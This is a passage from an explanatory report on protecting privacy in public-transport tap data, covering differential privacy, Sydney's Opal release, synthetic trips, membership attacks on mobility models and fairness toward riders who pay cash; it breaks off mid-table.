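Group size alone is also misleading. Pyrgelis and colleagues found only a weak signal in changing groups of 1,000 riders, while Guan and colleagues, using different data and a better attack, detected people in groups of the same size almost every time. The counts were tiny in both cases. The London riders averaged 728 station visits each, spread over 582 stations and 672 hours, so a group of 1,000 averaged about two people per station-hour. All 60 million Underground and train trips in the file would average about 300 taps per station-hour, and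 none of the three studies attacked counts of that size.

However, planners want tables of journeys between stations, which have far fewer trips per cell. The 582 stations form 338,724 pairs, so the 60 million trips, spread over every hour of four weeks, average about one trip for every four cells. Merging the four weeks into one typical week raises the average to one trip per cell, though most trips would fall in a few busy cells. Also merging the stations into 50 districts raises the average to about 140, which is enough to publish most daytime figures. At 3 a.m. many cells would still contain one or two people, so the authority would have to merge the night hours or withhold them.

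## Adding noise and generating synthetic trips

An authority that merges night hours or withholds small counts has to guess how much protection is enough, because the answer depends on what an attacker already knows. If it adds random errors of a chosen size to its figures, it can calculate the protection instead. It can also publish artificial trips that resemble the real ones. Both methods make the data less accurate, mostly at quiet stops, and some questions about whole journeys still require the real records.

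### A limit on what one tap can reveal

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data, or one trip, can change what an organisation publishes. A program that turns a file of card taps into noisy figures is differentially private if any given result is almost equally likely with or without any single tap in the file. Someone who sees the figures then can't confidently tell whether a particular tap was in the file, even if they know every other tap.

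The formula is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D and D′ are the two copies, M is the program, S is any set of possible results and P means probability. The inequality must hold whichever copy comes first. ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails, and is zero in the strictest version.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an even chance that a rider took a certain bus. If δ is zero, ε puts a ceiling on how sure the neighbour can become after reading the figures:

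| ε | Most that the two probabilities can differ | Neighbour's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

Researchers disagree on how high ε may go. Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, call values up to 1 strong and values up to 10 realistic. The table shows that the formula alone rules out little when ε is near 10.

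Epsilon is also known as the privacy budget, because every publication from the same data uses up some of it. If an authority published one count a hundred times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and recover the true figure. The epsilons of separate publications therefore add up. Twelve monthly tables at 0.5 each give a total epsilon of 6 for a rider who appears in all of them.

The usual way to meet the limit is the Laplace mechanism. The program adds a random number to each count, drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

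probability density of an error x = (1 ÷ 2b) × e^(−|x| ÷ b)

The scale b sets the typical size of the error. It equals k ÷ ε, where k is the largest total change the protected data can make to the counts. Half of all errors are smaller than 0.7 × b, and 95 per cent are smaller than 3 × b.

For example, if a stop has 12 boardings, ε is 0.5 and the protected data are one tap, then k is 1 and b is 2. If the published figure is 14 before rounding, the probability density at 14 is 0.092 for a true count of 12 and 0.056 for a true count of 11. The ratio of these densities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is exactly the permitted limit.

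### One tap or a whole month

In that example the authority protected a single tap. It could instead protect everything a rider did in a month. For trip data, the choice between the two matters more than the exact value of ε.

Suppose the authority publishes March boardings by stop and quarter-hour. Mill Lane had 12 boardings between 23:00 and 23:15 over the whole month, and Station Square had 12,000 between 08:00 and 08:15. No rider made more than 60 taps. Those 60 taps might all fall in one cell of the table or be spread over 60 cells, and the noise has to cover both cases, so k is 60 and the scale is 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120. The table also shows two choices in between:

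| Unit of protection | Most taps covered | Noise scale | Usual error (95% of cases) | Share of 12 boardings | Share of 12,000 boardings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap | 1 | 2 | Up to 6 | 50% | 0.05% |
| One day | 4 | 8 | Up to 24 | 200% | 0.2% |
| One week | 15 | 30 | Up to 90 | 750% | 0.75% |
| One month | 60 | 120 | Up to 360 | 3,000% | 3% |

Adding enough noise to protect a whole month of travel hardly affects the count at Station Square, where a planner can accept an error of 3 per cent, but it makes the count at Mill Lane useless. The published count for Mill Lane would be negative about 45 per cent of the time, and nobody could tell a stop with 12 boardings from one with 200.

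Protecting one tap keeps Mill Lane roughly usable but gives regular riders much less protection. If an attacker is interested in r of a rider's taps, the combined limit is r × ε. For a dialysis patient who travels to the clinic 13 times in a month, that is 6.5, which would let the neighbour go from an even chance to more than 99 per cent certainty. Miranda-Pascual, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *SoK*, a survey of methods for publishing movement data, where protecting each visit separately can hide a single trip to a hospital but not that somebody has been there several times.

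The survey also covers compromises, such as protecting any run of consecutive hours or any fixed number of consecutive records. Neither hides a habit that extends beyond the run, such as a gambler's visits to a casino throughout the day. Another option is to protect all of a person's visits to the same group of places without hiding whether that person appears in the data. This suits transport well, since people rarely need to hide that they use a city's buses but may want to hide that they use the clinic stop every other day.

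Protecting each point of a GPS track separately is the weakest choice, because nearby points depend on one another and random errors leave telltale zigzags. *SoK*, a survey by Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2024), describes software that learns how protected tracks differ from the original tracks, then brings other protected tracks closer to their originals. The survey advises researchers not to use point-by-point protection for tracks at all.

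An authority can protect a rider's whole month with less noise by capping what each rider contributes. If it counts at most ten taps per rider, chosen at random, k falls to 10 and the noise scale to 20. But the cap removes 50 of a heavy commuter's 60 taps, so the table would undercount the people who use the network most. The authority also needs linked records to apply the cap, although it can delete the links afterwards.

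Deciding on the zones before adding noise also makes zone totals more accurate. Suppose a planner needs the total for a district with 40 stops, and the authority adds enough noise to hide any single tap. If the authority adds noise to each stop's count and the planner sums the results, the total is typically off by about 18 boardings. If the authority sums the true counts first and adds noise once, the total is typically off by about 3.

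### Sydney's Opal release

Transport for NSW, the state transport authority, published counts from Sydney's Opal card in this way in 2017. The work fell to Data61, which a year later would measure how exposed Melbourne's riders were. According to Transport for NSW, the data cover two weeks, 25 to 31 July and 8 to 14 August 2016. Each original row held a card identifier, the date, the type of transport, and the minute and place of both the tap-on and the tap-off. Asghar, Tyler and Kaafar (2017), in *Differentially Private Release of Public Transport Data*, describe what Data61 did:

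1. Remove the card identifiers.
2. Group the times into quarter-hours, and replace bus stops with postcodes.
3. Split the rows by day and by train, bus, ferry or light rail, which makes 14 × 4 = 56 files. Each trip falls into only one file, so the budget for one file covers all of them.
4. Make six tables from each file. Four list only tap-on times, tap-on places, tap-off times or tap-off places. Two combine time and place, one for tap-ons and one for tap-offs.
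5. Leave counts of zero alone, and add Laplace noise to all the others. Data61 compared files in which one trip replaces another. That changes two counts, so the scale is 2 ÷ ε instead of 1 ÷ ε.
6. Delete every noisy count below a threshold of (2 ÷ ε) × ln(2 ÷ δ) + 1, and round the rest.

Data61 set δ at one in eight million for each table. The other settings follow from the choice of ε:

| Tables | ε for each | Noise scale | Smallest count published |
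|---|---|---|---|
| Four with only times or only places | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Two with both times and places | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Every trip contributes to all six tables, so the total ε is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. Asghar and colleagues concede that this is higher than usual but consider it reasonable because the tables contain no identifiers and do not link one trip to another. The formula alone gives little protection at ε = 8, as the neighbour's 99.97 per cent shows. Most of the practical protection comes from splitting trips into separate tables and deleting small counts.

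With these settings, a count of 23 would almost always be kept, usually with an error of no more than three. A count of 12 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of being kept. The noise therefore causes planners little trouble, but deleting small counts removes quiet places and late hours from the data altogether.

The largest loss is that planners cannot build an origin–destination table from the release, because it lists tap-ons and tap-offs in separate tables. Data61 explains that it separated them, and grouped stops and times, to keep the counts large enough to pass the threshold. The same program could have handled complete trips, but most combinations of two places and two times would have had too few passengers to be published.

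### The outside review and Data61's reply

The authority asked three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne to review the release. In *Privacy Assessment of De-identified Opal Data*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) concluded that the data could reasonably be public, mainly because the links between taps had been broken. The same three later found a stranger's card in Melbourne's data, where those links were intact.

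The reviewers also found weaknesses. The Manly ferry runs between two wharves, takes half an hour and taps passengers off automatically, so the true numbers boarding and leaving must be equal. On 25 July the release showed 33 people boarding at Circular Quay at 07:00 and 32 leaving at Manly at 07:30. From many such pairs, the reviewers estimated the noise scale at about 1.4, whereas Data61's settings imply 1. They had not seen the full technical account, and they argued that the authority should publish its settings because outsiders can work them out anyway. Data61 agreed in principle but noted that commercial concerns can limit what it publishes.

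Another criticism was that Data61 added no noise to counts of zero, so any figure in the release proves that at least one person was there. If only one person ever uses a certain stop at 5 a.m. and the table shows 18 boardings there at that time, an attacker knows that person travelled that day. For this to happen, the noise would have to turn a 1 into an 18, and the reviewers put the chance of that at about two in a million. For a group of twelve, the chance would be about one in 200. With Data61's actual settings, the chance for a lone rider is below one in 16 million.

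The reviewers recommended adding noise to zero counts too. In *On the Privacy of the Opal Data Release* (Asghar, Tyler and Kaafar, 2017), Data61 replied that this can be impossible to compute, since four fields with a thousand values each give a trillion combinations. It also said the noise would create trips on routes that don't exist and confuse people who use the data. The computing argument is weak for this release, because its largest tables have only two fields. With 96 quarter-hours and a few hundred places, there are tens of thousands of combinations a day, which any laptop can handle. The argument about impossible trips is better, though a list of the services that run would solve much of the problem. Data61 accepted that such a list could work but said it had lacked the time.

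The reviewers also recovered a figure that the threshold had removed. For the quarter-hour after midnight on 12 August, one table showed 91 people getting off ferries at Manly and 41 at Circular Quay, and listed no other wharf. The table with times alone showed a total of 150. The timetable suggested that the missing 18 got off at Cremorne Point. Culnane and colleagues gave a range of 16 to 20 passengers with 99 per cent confidence. That range is too narrow, because the estimate combines three noisy figures whose errors typically add up to three or four passengers, so a count of about 12 would also fit.

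Data61 denied that this was a breach, arguing that the total budget of 8 already allows for comparisons between tables. That is mathematically correct, and nobody can be identified from the number. But an official who deletes small counts probably expects them to stay hidden. The reviewers proposed adding noise once, to the table with times and places, and calculating the other tables from it. The totals would then leave out everyone in counts below the threshold, so Data61 preferred separate tables.

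The two sides disagreed most about reusing the method. Culnane and colleagues would not apply it to more sensitive data, such as records of whole trips. Data61 answered that the program deletes rare rows whatever they contain, so such data would only make the result less useful. That argument holds as long as each row in a group belongs to a different person. The Opal tables nearly meet this condition, because nobody boards 18 times at one place in a quarter-hour. If an authority pooled a month of complete trips, a regular commuter could pass the threshold alone, as in Louisville's scooter data.

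Data61 considered protecting whole riders but rejected the idea because there is no firm limit on how many trips a person makes, and the noise would have been too large. A commuter with 20 train trips in the two weeks therefore has a formal limit on privacy loss of 20 × 8 = 160, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Transport for NSW tells the public that the process "guarantees" that the release contains nothing that can identify an individual, but differential privacy as applied here only limits how much any single trip can change the tables.

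### Keeping whole journeys

Some researchers have tried to add noise while keeping the two ends of each trip linked. *Differentially Private Trajectory Data Publication* (Chen, Fung and Desai, 2011) uses card records from Montreal's transit agency, which was already sharing such records with outside researchers. With 1,000 stations and journeys of up to 20 stops, there are about 10^60 possible journeys, far too many to list and add noise to each one. The method instead groups journeys that begin with the same stations into a tree, adds noise to the count on each branch, and extends only the branches whose noisy counts are large enough.

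In a made-up example, the program first counts 400 riders whose records begin at Mill Lane, then the 250 of them who went on to Station Square, then the 90 of those who continued to the hospital. Each level of this tree uses part of the privacy budget. If ε is 1 and is split equally across the three levels, the noise scale is 3, and the noisy hospital count is usually within 9 of the true 90. The program stops following a branch when its noisy count is too small. Once the tree is finished, the program generates a set of journeys that match the noisy counts.

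The Montreal researchers report that the result was still useful for counting passengers and finding common routes. One criticism in the 2024 survey is that such trees need a fixed list of places. That is a serious drawback for GPS tracks but not for fare cards, because an operator has a list of its stations. The tree still loses rare journeys, and the noise grows relative to the count with each further stop.

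### How software makes synthetic trips

Synthetic data are artificial trips produced by a model fitted to real ones. The simplest model is a table of probabilities. If 600 of 1,000 morning passengers from Mill Lane change at Station Square, the program sends each artificial morning passenger from Mill Lane there with a probability of 60 per cent. It then uses the probabilities for Station Square to choose the next stop, and repeats this until the trip ends. PrivTrace, a method of this kind, divides the map into squares, which are smaller where there are more trips, and records the probability of moving from each square to another. It adds noise to these probabilities before it generates trips.

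Newer systems generate synthetic trips with neural networks. Some train one network to produce trips and another to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves as the other does. Others use a diffusion model, which starts with random points and gradually removes the randomness until a plausible trip remains. Planners like the result because it looks like ordinary trip data, works in their usual software, and gives each artificial passenger a complete journey.

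Synthetic trips can reveal where a real person goes, although sellers sometimes argue that artificial passengers have no privacy to lose. Suppose that only one real rider boards at Elm Park at 04:30, and she goes to the dialysis clinic. A table of probabilities built from the real trips will show a 100 per cent chance of going to the clinic after boarding there at that time. Every artificial passenger who boards at Elm Park at 04:30 will therefore go to the clinic too, and a neighbour who sees the real rider leave home can work out her destination.

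Real trips can also leak when the software generates artificial ones. Some programs need information for each new trip, such as the speed, the starting point or even a complete real trip. Buchholz and colleagues found that one widely cited program, LSTM-TrajGAN, can copy its input if trained for too long. They also rebuilt real trips from its output with the software that undoes noise in GPS tracks.

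### Who remains exposed

The best-known test of synthetic data used hospital and census-type records. In *Synthetic Data* (2020, published at a security conference in 2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso measured how much safer people are when an organisation publishes synthetic records instead of the real ones. They ran a membership attack much like those on plain counts, in which the attacker uses similar records of other people to learn what the output looks like with and without the target. They scored protection from 0, no better than publishing the real records, to 1, complete protection against this attack.

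Five people picked at random from the records scored close to 1, but people with unusual records scored lower. In the Texas hospital data, four of five such patients averaged less than 0.8 across three kinds of generator, and one scored almost 0 when the generator was a neural network. The organisation could not predict which patients would be exposed, because that depended on the generator and on which features the attacker examined. The equivalent people in trip data are those with few fellow travellers, such as the night nurse. In the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, membership attacks also succeeded against synthetic trips.

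Stadler and colleagues also tested generators with differential privacy built in. At first, two of the five unusual patients scored below 0.1, although the formula implied at least 0.89. The programs had taken the categories and the minimum and maximum values directly from the real data, without adding noise, so a patient with a unique value could still be detected. After the researchers corrected this, the protection mostly matched the formula. Transport authorities can avoid the mistake more easily than hospitals because their lists of stops and operating hours are public.

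The price was accuracy. The researchers trained software on 1,000 records to sort patients into five levels of mortality risk:

| Training data | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2 |
| Records with rare values removed and details rounded | 70.5 |
| Synthetic records | 68.0 |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 62.0 |

Simple averages were distorted more. A typical accommodation charge was about 10,000 dollars in the real records and over 200,000 in the synthetic ones, partly because the generator had to use a range of charges taken from other data. Traditional rounding and deletion preserved accuracy better, and everyone could see what had been removed. But these methods left three of the five unusual patients poorly protected, and synthetic data protected those three better. Stadler and colleagues therefore show that organisations can't assume synthetic data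 offers a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy without testing it, but not that the older methods are safe.

### How accurate protected trips are

According to surveys from 2023 and 2024, nobody has yet found a way to generate synthetic trips that are both private and useful. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues proved that several published methods claimed to be differentially private are not. One common error was to add noise only to the trips that occurred and leave all other possible trips at zero. Opal's program does the same, but its threshold and its δ account for the small resulting risk. Buchholz and colleagues found the same mistakes in later work. They set five requirements, including a correct proof, a sensible unit of protection and useful results, and found no trip generator that met them all. They also tried six generators from other fields on movement data, and none reproduced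 where people went.

Their 2025 study measured how much privacy protection reduces the usefulness of synthetic trips. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on 1.56 million taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, and on 69,504 tracks recorded by 182 people, mostly in Beijing. To add differential privacy, they limited how much any one trip could change the network at each training step, then added noise to the change. They set ε at 10 for each trip.

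The protected Porto trips kept the overall shape of the city's traffic but no longer showed the road network. They might be good enough for a map of busy districts, but not for choosing a street for a bus lane. Protection roughly doubled the error of two leading designs on one measure of the distance between real and artificial positions. The results for the smaller dataset were largely unusable. The diffusion model performed best without protection, but a design with two competing networks performed best with it, so an authority can't choose a generator by its unprotected results. Most of the protected networks still beat PrivTrace on the Porto data.

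These results are poor even though the test was easier than real use in two ways. The networks produced only positions, and a timetable planner also needs times. The protection also applied to each trip separately. The 182 people contributed an average of 382 tracks each, so the formal limit on privacy loss for a whole person was about 3,800. Stronger protection would have reduced accuracy further. A larger dataset would improve it, and a big city's fare system records more trips in a day or two than the whole Porto file contains. No study discussed in this section has tested neural networks on fare data of that size with protection for whole riders.

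### Supervised access to the real records

Planners who need small numbers or complete journeys can analyse the records where they are held instead of receiving a copy. *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (2018) describes OPAL ("open algorithms"), a project that takes this approach with phone data and is unrelated to Sydney's Opal card. The phone company Orange, the MIT Media Lab and three partners set it up. The data stay behind each phone company's firewall. Researchers can run only programs that the project has certified, and they receive only totals.

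A transport authority could do the same for a university that wants to study night journeys to a hospital:

1. The researchers submit their question and a program, which they have tested on synthetic trips.
2. A member of the authority's staff runs the program on coded taps, on a computer with no outside connection.
3. A second person checks the results for small groups, and compares them with earlier results so that nobody can find a hidden count by subtraction.
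4. The researchers receive the approved table, and the authority keeps a log of what it released.

Under this arrangement, synthetic trips can be inaccurate, because the researchers use them only to find errors in their program and the final figures come from real taps. The arrangement would also have suited Portland's dispute with Replica, since an auditor could have tested accuracy without taking any phone records away.

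Teague, Culnane and Rubinstein, the Opal reviewers, distinguish "expert environments" from wider release of individual records in the introduction to their guide for Victoria's privacy regulator. Supervising access does not make the records anonymous. They are still linked, so data protection law applies, and a dishonest employee could misuse them. Supervision also takes staff time, and a researcher may wait weeks for a table that takes seconds to calculate. An authority with few analysts may be able to supervise only a handful of projects a year.

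### Choosing between the three

The choice depends on the smallest group of riders that matters to the decision. An authority can work through it in this order:

1. If counts will answer the question, calculate the smallest count that the noise leaves usable. It is about 3 × k ÷ (ε × t), where k is the most taps that the protection covers and t is the error that the planner can accept. With ε at 0.5 and an acceptable error of 10 per cent, the answer is 60 boardings if the authority protects single taps, and 3,600 if it protects a rider's month of 60. If most cells are larger than that, publish noisy counts. If they are not, merge cells and try again. For public tables that appear every month, protect the rider's month wherever the counts are large enough.
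2. If outsiders need rows that look like trips, for teaching or for testing software, give them synthetic trips from a generator with differential privacy. Before release, run a membership attack on riders with unusual routines and compare the artificial trips with real passenger counts. Tell users not to base decisions about small groups on them.
3. If the decision depends on a small group or on complete journeys, keep the records where they are and supervise the analysis.

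The 12 late boardings at Mill Lane fail the test for noisy counts under either unit of protection, and a synthetic trip generator would probably lose or distort them. To find out whether those passengers are hospital staff who would use a direct bus, someone has to query the real tap data. The published answer can be as brief as "fewer than 20 riders, most of them travelling from the hospital".

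## Training planning models on trip data

Planners can fit a model to last year's tap records to forecast how many people will board at each stop next month, and the authority can set its timetable by the forecast. The taps then continue to influence decisions after the authority has deleted them, and those decisions also affect people who never appeared in the data.

### From taps to a timetable

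Take a forecast of boardings on route 12, which stops at Mill Lane. Tziorvas, Tritsarolis and Theodoridis (2026), in *Bikelution*, built a forecast of this kind for hire bikes, and a bus version would work in much the same way:

1. Count last year's taps by stop and hour. From here on the analyst no longer needs the card codes.
2. Add facts that might explain the counts, such as the weekday, public holidays, school terms, and boardings an hour and a week earlier.
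3. Fit the model. The software builds many small decision trees, and each one corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left.
4. Test the model on later weeks that played no part in the fitting.
5. Turn the forecast into service. If the model predicts 240 passengers on the busiest stretch between eight and nine, and the authority plans for 60 on each bus, route 12 needs four buses in that hour.

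Privacy and fairness can fail at each stage:

| Stage | Privacy failure | Fairness failure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Analysts keep card codes that the forecast doesn't need | Riders without taps are missing |
| Fitting | The model stores one rider's habits | The model treats low use of a poor service as low demand |
| Testing | Nobody tries to extract riders' data | The test weeks lack the same riders |
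| Deciding | Staff look up who uses a quiet bus | The authority cuts a route because its riders are badly recorded |

### Whether training fits the purpose

Purpose limitation doesn't stop an authority from training this model. A forecast of boardings by stop is statistical work, and its results are aggregates.

A model that predicts where each cardholder will go next is harder to justify, because its results describe individuals. Letting a supplier use tap records to improve a product it sells to other cities is also harder to justify. That use serves the supplier, so the authority needs a separate justification for sharing the records, and the supplier needs its own legal basis.

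The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any data use that is likely to put people at high risk, and it names large-scale monitoring of public places as an example. A year of linked taps from a whole city will usually qualify. The assessment has to describe the use, show that it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people and list the measures against them. For the route 12 forecast, that means answering questions like these:

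| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which decision will the forecast inform? | The routes and timetable changes it covers |
| Does the model need taps? | Its error compared with that of a model fitted to passenger counters |
| Can anyone extract a rider's habits from it? | An attack on the finished model |
| Who is missing? | Taps compared with passenger counts, district by district |
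| What happens when a rider objects? | The date of the next retraining |
| What would reopen the assessment? | New data fields, a longer period or a new recipient |

The organisation must also consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, riders or their representatives. If a high risk remains after the planned measures, the organisation must consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to reply and can take six more. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish the result.

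Transport bodies write such assessments routinely, but a completed form is weak evidence of safety. Melbourne's operator claimed in its assessment that riders would be hard to find but never tested this. Answering the second and third questions in the table requires measurements that the authority can make only once it has a trial version of the model, so the assessment has to continue through development.

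### When a rider objects

If the rider behind K7Q2 objects to the use of their taps for planning and the authority agrees, the authority can delete the taps from the training file in minutes, but the existing model has already been trained on them.

In a forecast by stop and time of day, one rider usually makes little difference. If Mill Lane averages 23 boardings between 07:45 and 08:00 over 20 weekdays, and rider K7Q2 accounts for 15 of the 460 taps, the average without that rider is 22.25. But if the same rider made ten of the 12 boardings after 23:00 in March, the late-evening forecast largely reflects one person's routine.

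The simplest remedy is to retrain on a schedule. A small forecasting model takes little computing to fit, so an authority can rebuild it every three months from the remaining taps and remove each objector's influence within that time. This works only if the authority also deletes the old versions of the model. For large neural networks, researchers have proposed "machine unlearning", which is meant to remove the influence of chosen records without full retraining. The authority would need to test the model to be sure that unlearning had worked.

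Data protection law applies to the model itself if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. A transport authority that claims its model is anonymous must be able to show this. If it can't, riders' rights apply to the model as well as to the training data.

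American regulators have gone further in some settlements. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Its 2024 order against the location broker X-Mode covered both the data and products made from it.

*Where Have You Been?* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the danger of deleting only the training file. If a company erases its trip data when the retention period ends but keeps the model, an employee can query the model and recover some of the erased data.

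### What a trained model can reveal

Cai and colleagues tested this on software that recommends places to visit. They trained it on check-ins, which people make when they tell an app where they are. One of their two datasets came from 1,070 Foursquare users in New York. To find a user's most-visited place, their attack works as follows:

1. Enter the user's identifier with a place chosen at random, as if the user were there now.
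2. Record how likely the model rates every place in the city as the next stop.
3. Repeat with about 50 random places, and average the ratings.
4. Take the place with the highest average.

Against the most accurate of the three models tested, the attack found the right place for about 30 per cent of users. Random guessing would succeed well under once in a thousand tries. The attack works because the model keeps predicting a person's favourite places whatever the starting point.

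It also needs the user's identifier as an input, which a forecast of boardings by stop does not use. The first protection is therefore to leave card codes out of any model that works without them.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, measured how far models that predict people's next location memorise particular trips instead of learning general patterns. They used phone records from Shanghai and Shenzhen, and the positions of 100,000 people in an undisclosed Japanese city that other researchers had identified. They took 2,000 three-day tracks from each dataset for training and compared each track with at least 100 unseen tracks of a similar shape elsewhere in the city. A model that had learned only how people move should give the training and unseen tracks similar probabilities, so about 10 per cent of the training tracks would fall in the most likely tenth of their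 comparison group.

For a simple neural network, the shares were far higher:

| Data | Training tracks in the most likely tenth (%) |
|---|---|
| Shanghai phone records | 22 |
| Shenzhen phone records | 67 |
| Japanese phone positions | 89 |

Some of this excess comes from the small training set. A model trained on only 2,000 tracks rates many places in the comparison tracks as unlikely because they never appeared in its training data. A city's fare system would supply far more trips per stop. Kouam and colleagues also filled gaps in the tracks with each person's presumed home and workplace, which makes people look more regular than they are.

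In the Shenzhen data, people with fixed routines and few destinations were the most exposed. In attacks on check-in data, Cai and colleagues found that places with few other visitors were the easiest to tie to a person. A commuter who goes to a small clinic every week is at risk for both reasons.

Memorisation also made the tracks easier to recover. Kouam and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a 72-hour track and tries the model's most likely continuations in turn. The attacker generally needed fewer attempts for tracks the model had strongly memorised, although the link was weaker in some of the data. The experiment shows which people an attacker would find first, but not how many people in a city an attacker could find.

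### No safe kind of model

In Kouam and colleagues' results for seven models on the Shenzhen data, accurate models do not always leak more, and small ones are not always safe. The last column gives the average position of a training track within its comparison group, where 0 means the model strongly favours the training track and 0.5 means it has no preference.

| Model | Next place correct (%) | Position of training tracks |
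|---|---|---|
| DeepMove, local version | 92.7 | 0.28 |
| DeepMove, version with a user code | 92.4 | 0.22 |
| Markov chain (a table of probabilities) | 91.3 | 0.25 |
| Neural network, three days of input | 90.0 | 0.07 |
| Neural network, one day of input | 89.7 | 0.10 |
| LSTPM | 86.5 | 0.32 |
| Graph-Flashback | 32.0 | 0.05 |

Graph-Flashback has very little capacity and was by far the least accurate model, yet it memorised the most. The most accurate model memorised less than most. But Cai and colleagues found that better recommendation models tended to leak more, with exceptions. An authority therefore has to test the model it intends to use. Building the comparison groups is most of the work in Kouam and colleagues' test, and the authority can reuse them for every later model.

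Software that generates artificial trips gives similarly mixed results. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a membership inference attack on four published generators, giving the attacker a full copy of each model. The attack scored 0.70 on MoveSim and between 0.49 and 0.50 on the other three, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Other attacks have succeeded against such software, so the three low scores show only that this simple attack failed.

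Some privacy tests can't detect whether a model has copied its training trips. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports that an attack on its synthetic trips succeeded only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and concludes that privacy protection is strong. But the attack's task was to distinguish real training trips from synthetic ones. It would also succeed 50 per cent of the time against a generator that copied its training trips exactly, because the copies would be identical to the originals. A proper test compares trips that the developers used in training with real trips that they held back.

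The closest experiment to the route 12 forecast is in *Privacy-Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System Utilizing Distributed Data* (2024), which describes a membership attack on a model that sorts taxi demand at a given place and time into classes such as low, medium and high. The attack works because such models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Each record consists of a place, a time and the pattern of past demand, so a successful attack reveals nothing about any one passenger in a busy district, but it can where a single person accounts for most of the demand, as with the late boardings at Mill Lane.

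### The price of training with noise

An authority can limit what any model stores by adding noise while it trains. Bouras and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both describe the standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent:

1. Take a small batch of training examples and calculate the change that each would make to the model.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a limit C. If g is the change and |g| its size, multiply g by C ÷ |g|. With C at 10, a change of size 25 shrinks to 40 per cent of itself.
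3. Add the changes together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the model, and add the privacy used to a running total of ε.

Training with differential privacy adds noise so that no single example can have much effect on the finished model. When Cai and colleagues trained their best model this way, with ε set to 5, the right place was among its top ten suggestions only 4.97 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without noise. The model had more than 4,000 places to choose from and only about 60 check-ins per person, so the noise hid each person's habits.

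They also tried protecting only the sensitive part of the data, by training the software first without noise on records with the sensitive places blanked out, then with noise on the full records. This cut the success rate of the attack on people's most-visited places from about 30 per cent to 1 per cent, but reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent. The method was much worse at hiding whether somebody had ever visited a given place. No defence they tried stopped all the attacks with only a small loss of accuracy.

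These losses are for predictions about individuals, so a forecast by stop should suffer less. However, the standard method would protect only single training examples, and in the route 12 model an example is one stop in one hour. A rider with 60 taps a month may contribute to 60 examples. The authority can instead add enough noise to the counts to protect a rider's whole month, then fit the model to the noisy counts. Anything calculated from protected counts keeps their protection. Like the noisy counts, the forecast is good for busy stops and poor for quiet ones, because the noise is larger relative to a small count.

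Bouras and colleagues point out that such noise doesn't hide facts about a group. A model trained with it could still show that most people who board at a certain stop work nights.

### Training without pooling the trips

Federated learning trains a shared model while keeping each organisation's trips on its own computers. A server sends the model to several participants, each trains it on its own data and returns the changed version, and the server combines these and repeats the cycle. The method suits a city where several bike companies won't show one another their records, but it is of little use to an authority that already holds every smart-card tap in its own database.

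Tziorvas and colleagues measured the cost using past bike trips from three cities. They trained the same kind of forecast once on pooled data and once by federated learning, and compared the average error in the number of bikes arriving at a station in an hour:

| City | Pooled, one hour ahead | Federated, one hour ahead | Increase in error | Increase six hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 1.93 | 2.09 | 8% | 11% |
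| New York | 2.07 | 2.25 | 9% | 5% |
| Chicago | 1.27 | 1.56 | 23% | 10% |

Tziorvas and colleagues call the results comparable, and the federated model's average error is only a fifth of a bike per hour higher. But at busier stations the model gave a constant minimal forecast, which they attribute to differences between the participants' data. An operator that relied on it would send too few vans to the stations where shortages are worst.

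*Bikelution* measures accuracy but doesn't test a privacy attack. Federated learning keeps the raw trips in place, but the participants still exchange models fitted to those trips, and a fitted model can memorise trip data. In *Bikelution* the server passes the decision trees built by each participant to the others. To limit what those trees reveal, the participants would also have to add noise, which would further reduce accuracy by an amount the experiment doesn't measure.

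### Riders who leave no taps

None of these methods helps riders whose trips are missing from the data. Cash payers leave no linked records, people without smartphones don't appear in phone panels, and some riders opt out. These riders are not spread evenly across the population. *MobilityMirror* (Rodriguez, Salimi and colleagues, 2018) reports that card data in Seattle over-represent employees of technology companies and other large organisations, while people in other neighbourhoods typically pay cash. This pattern follows race and income.

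Suppose an authority has 20 buses an hour to divide between two districts, Mill and Elm, and each bus carries 100 people. In each district 1,000 people travel in the morning peak. Ninety per cent of riders in Mill tap a card, and 60 per cent in Elm, where many pay cash. Each year the authority fits its model to the taps and divides the buses in proportion to the forecast. Assume that riders who can't get on give up and find another way to travel:

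| Year | Buses to Mill | Buses to Elm | Boardings in Mill | Boardings in Elm | Taps in Mill | Taps in Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 480 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 420 |
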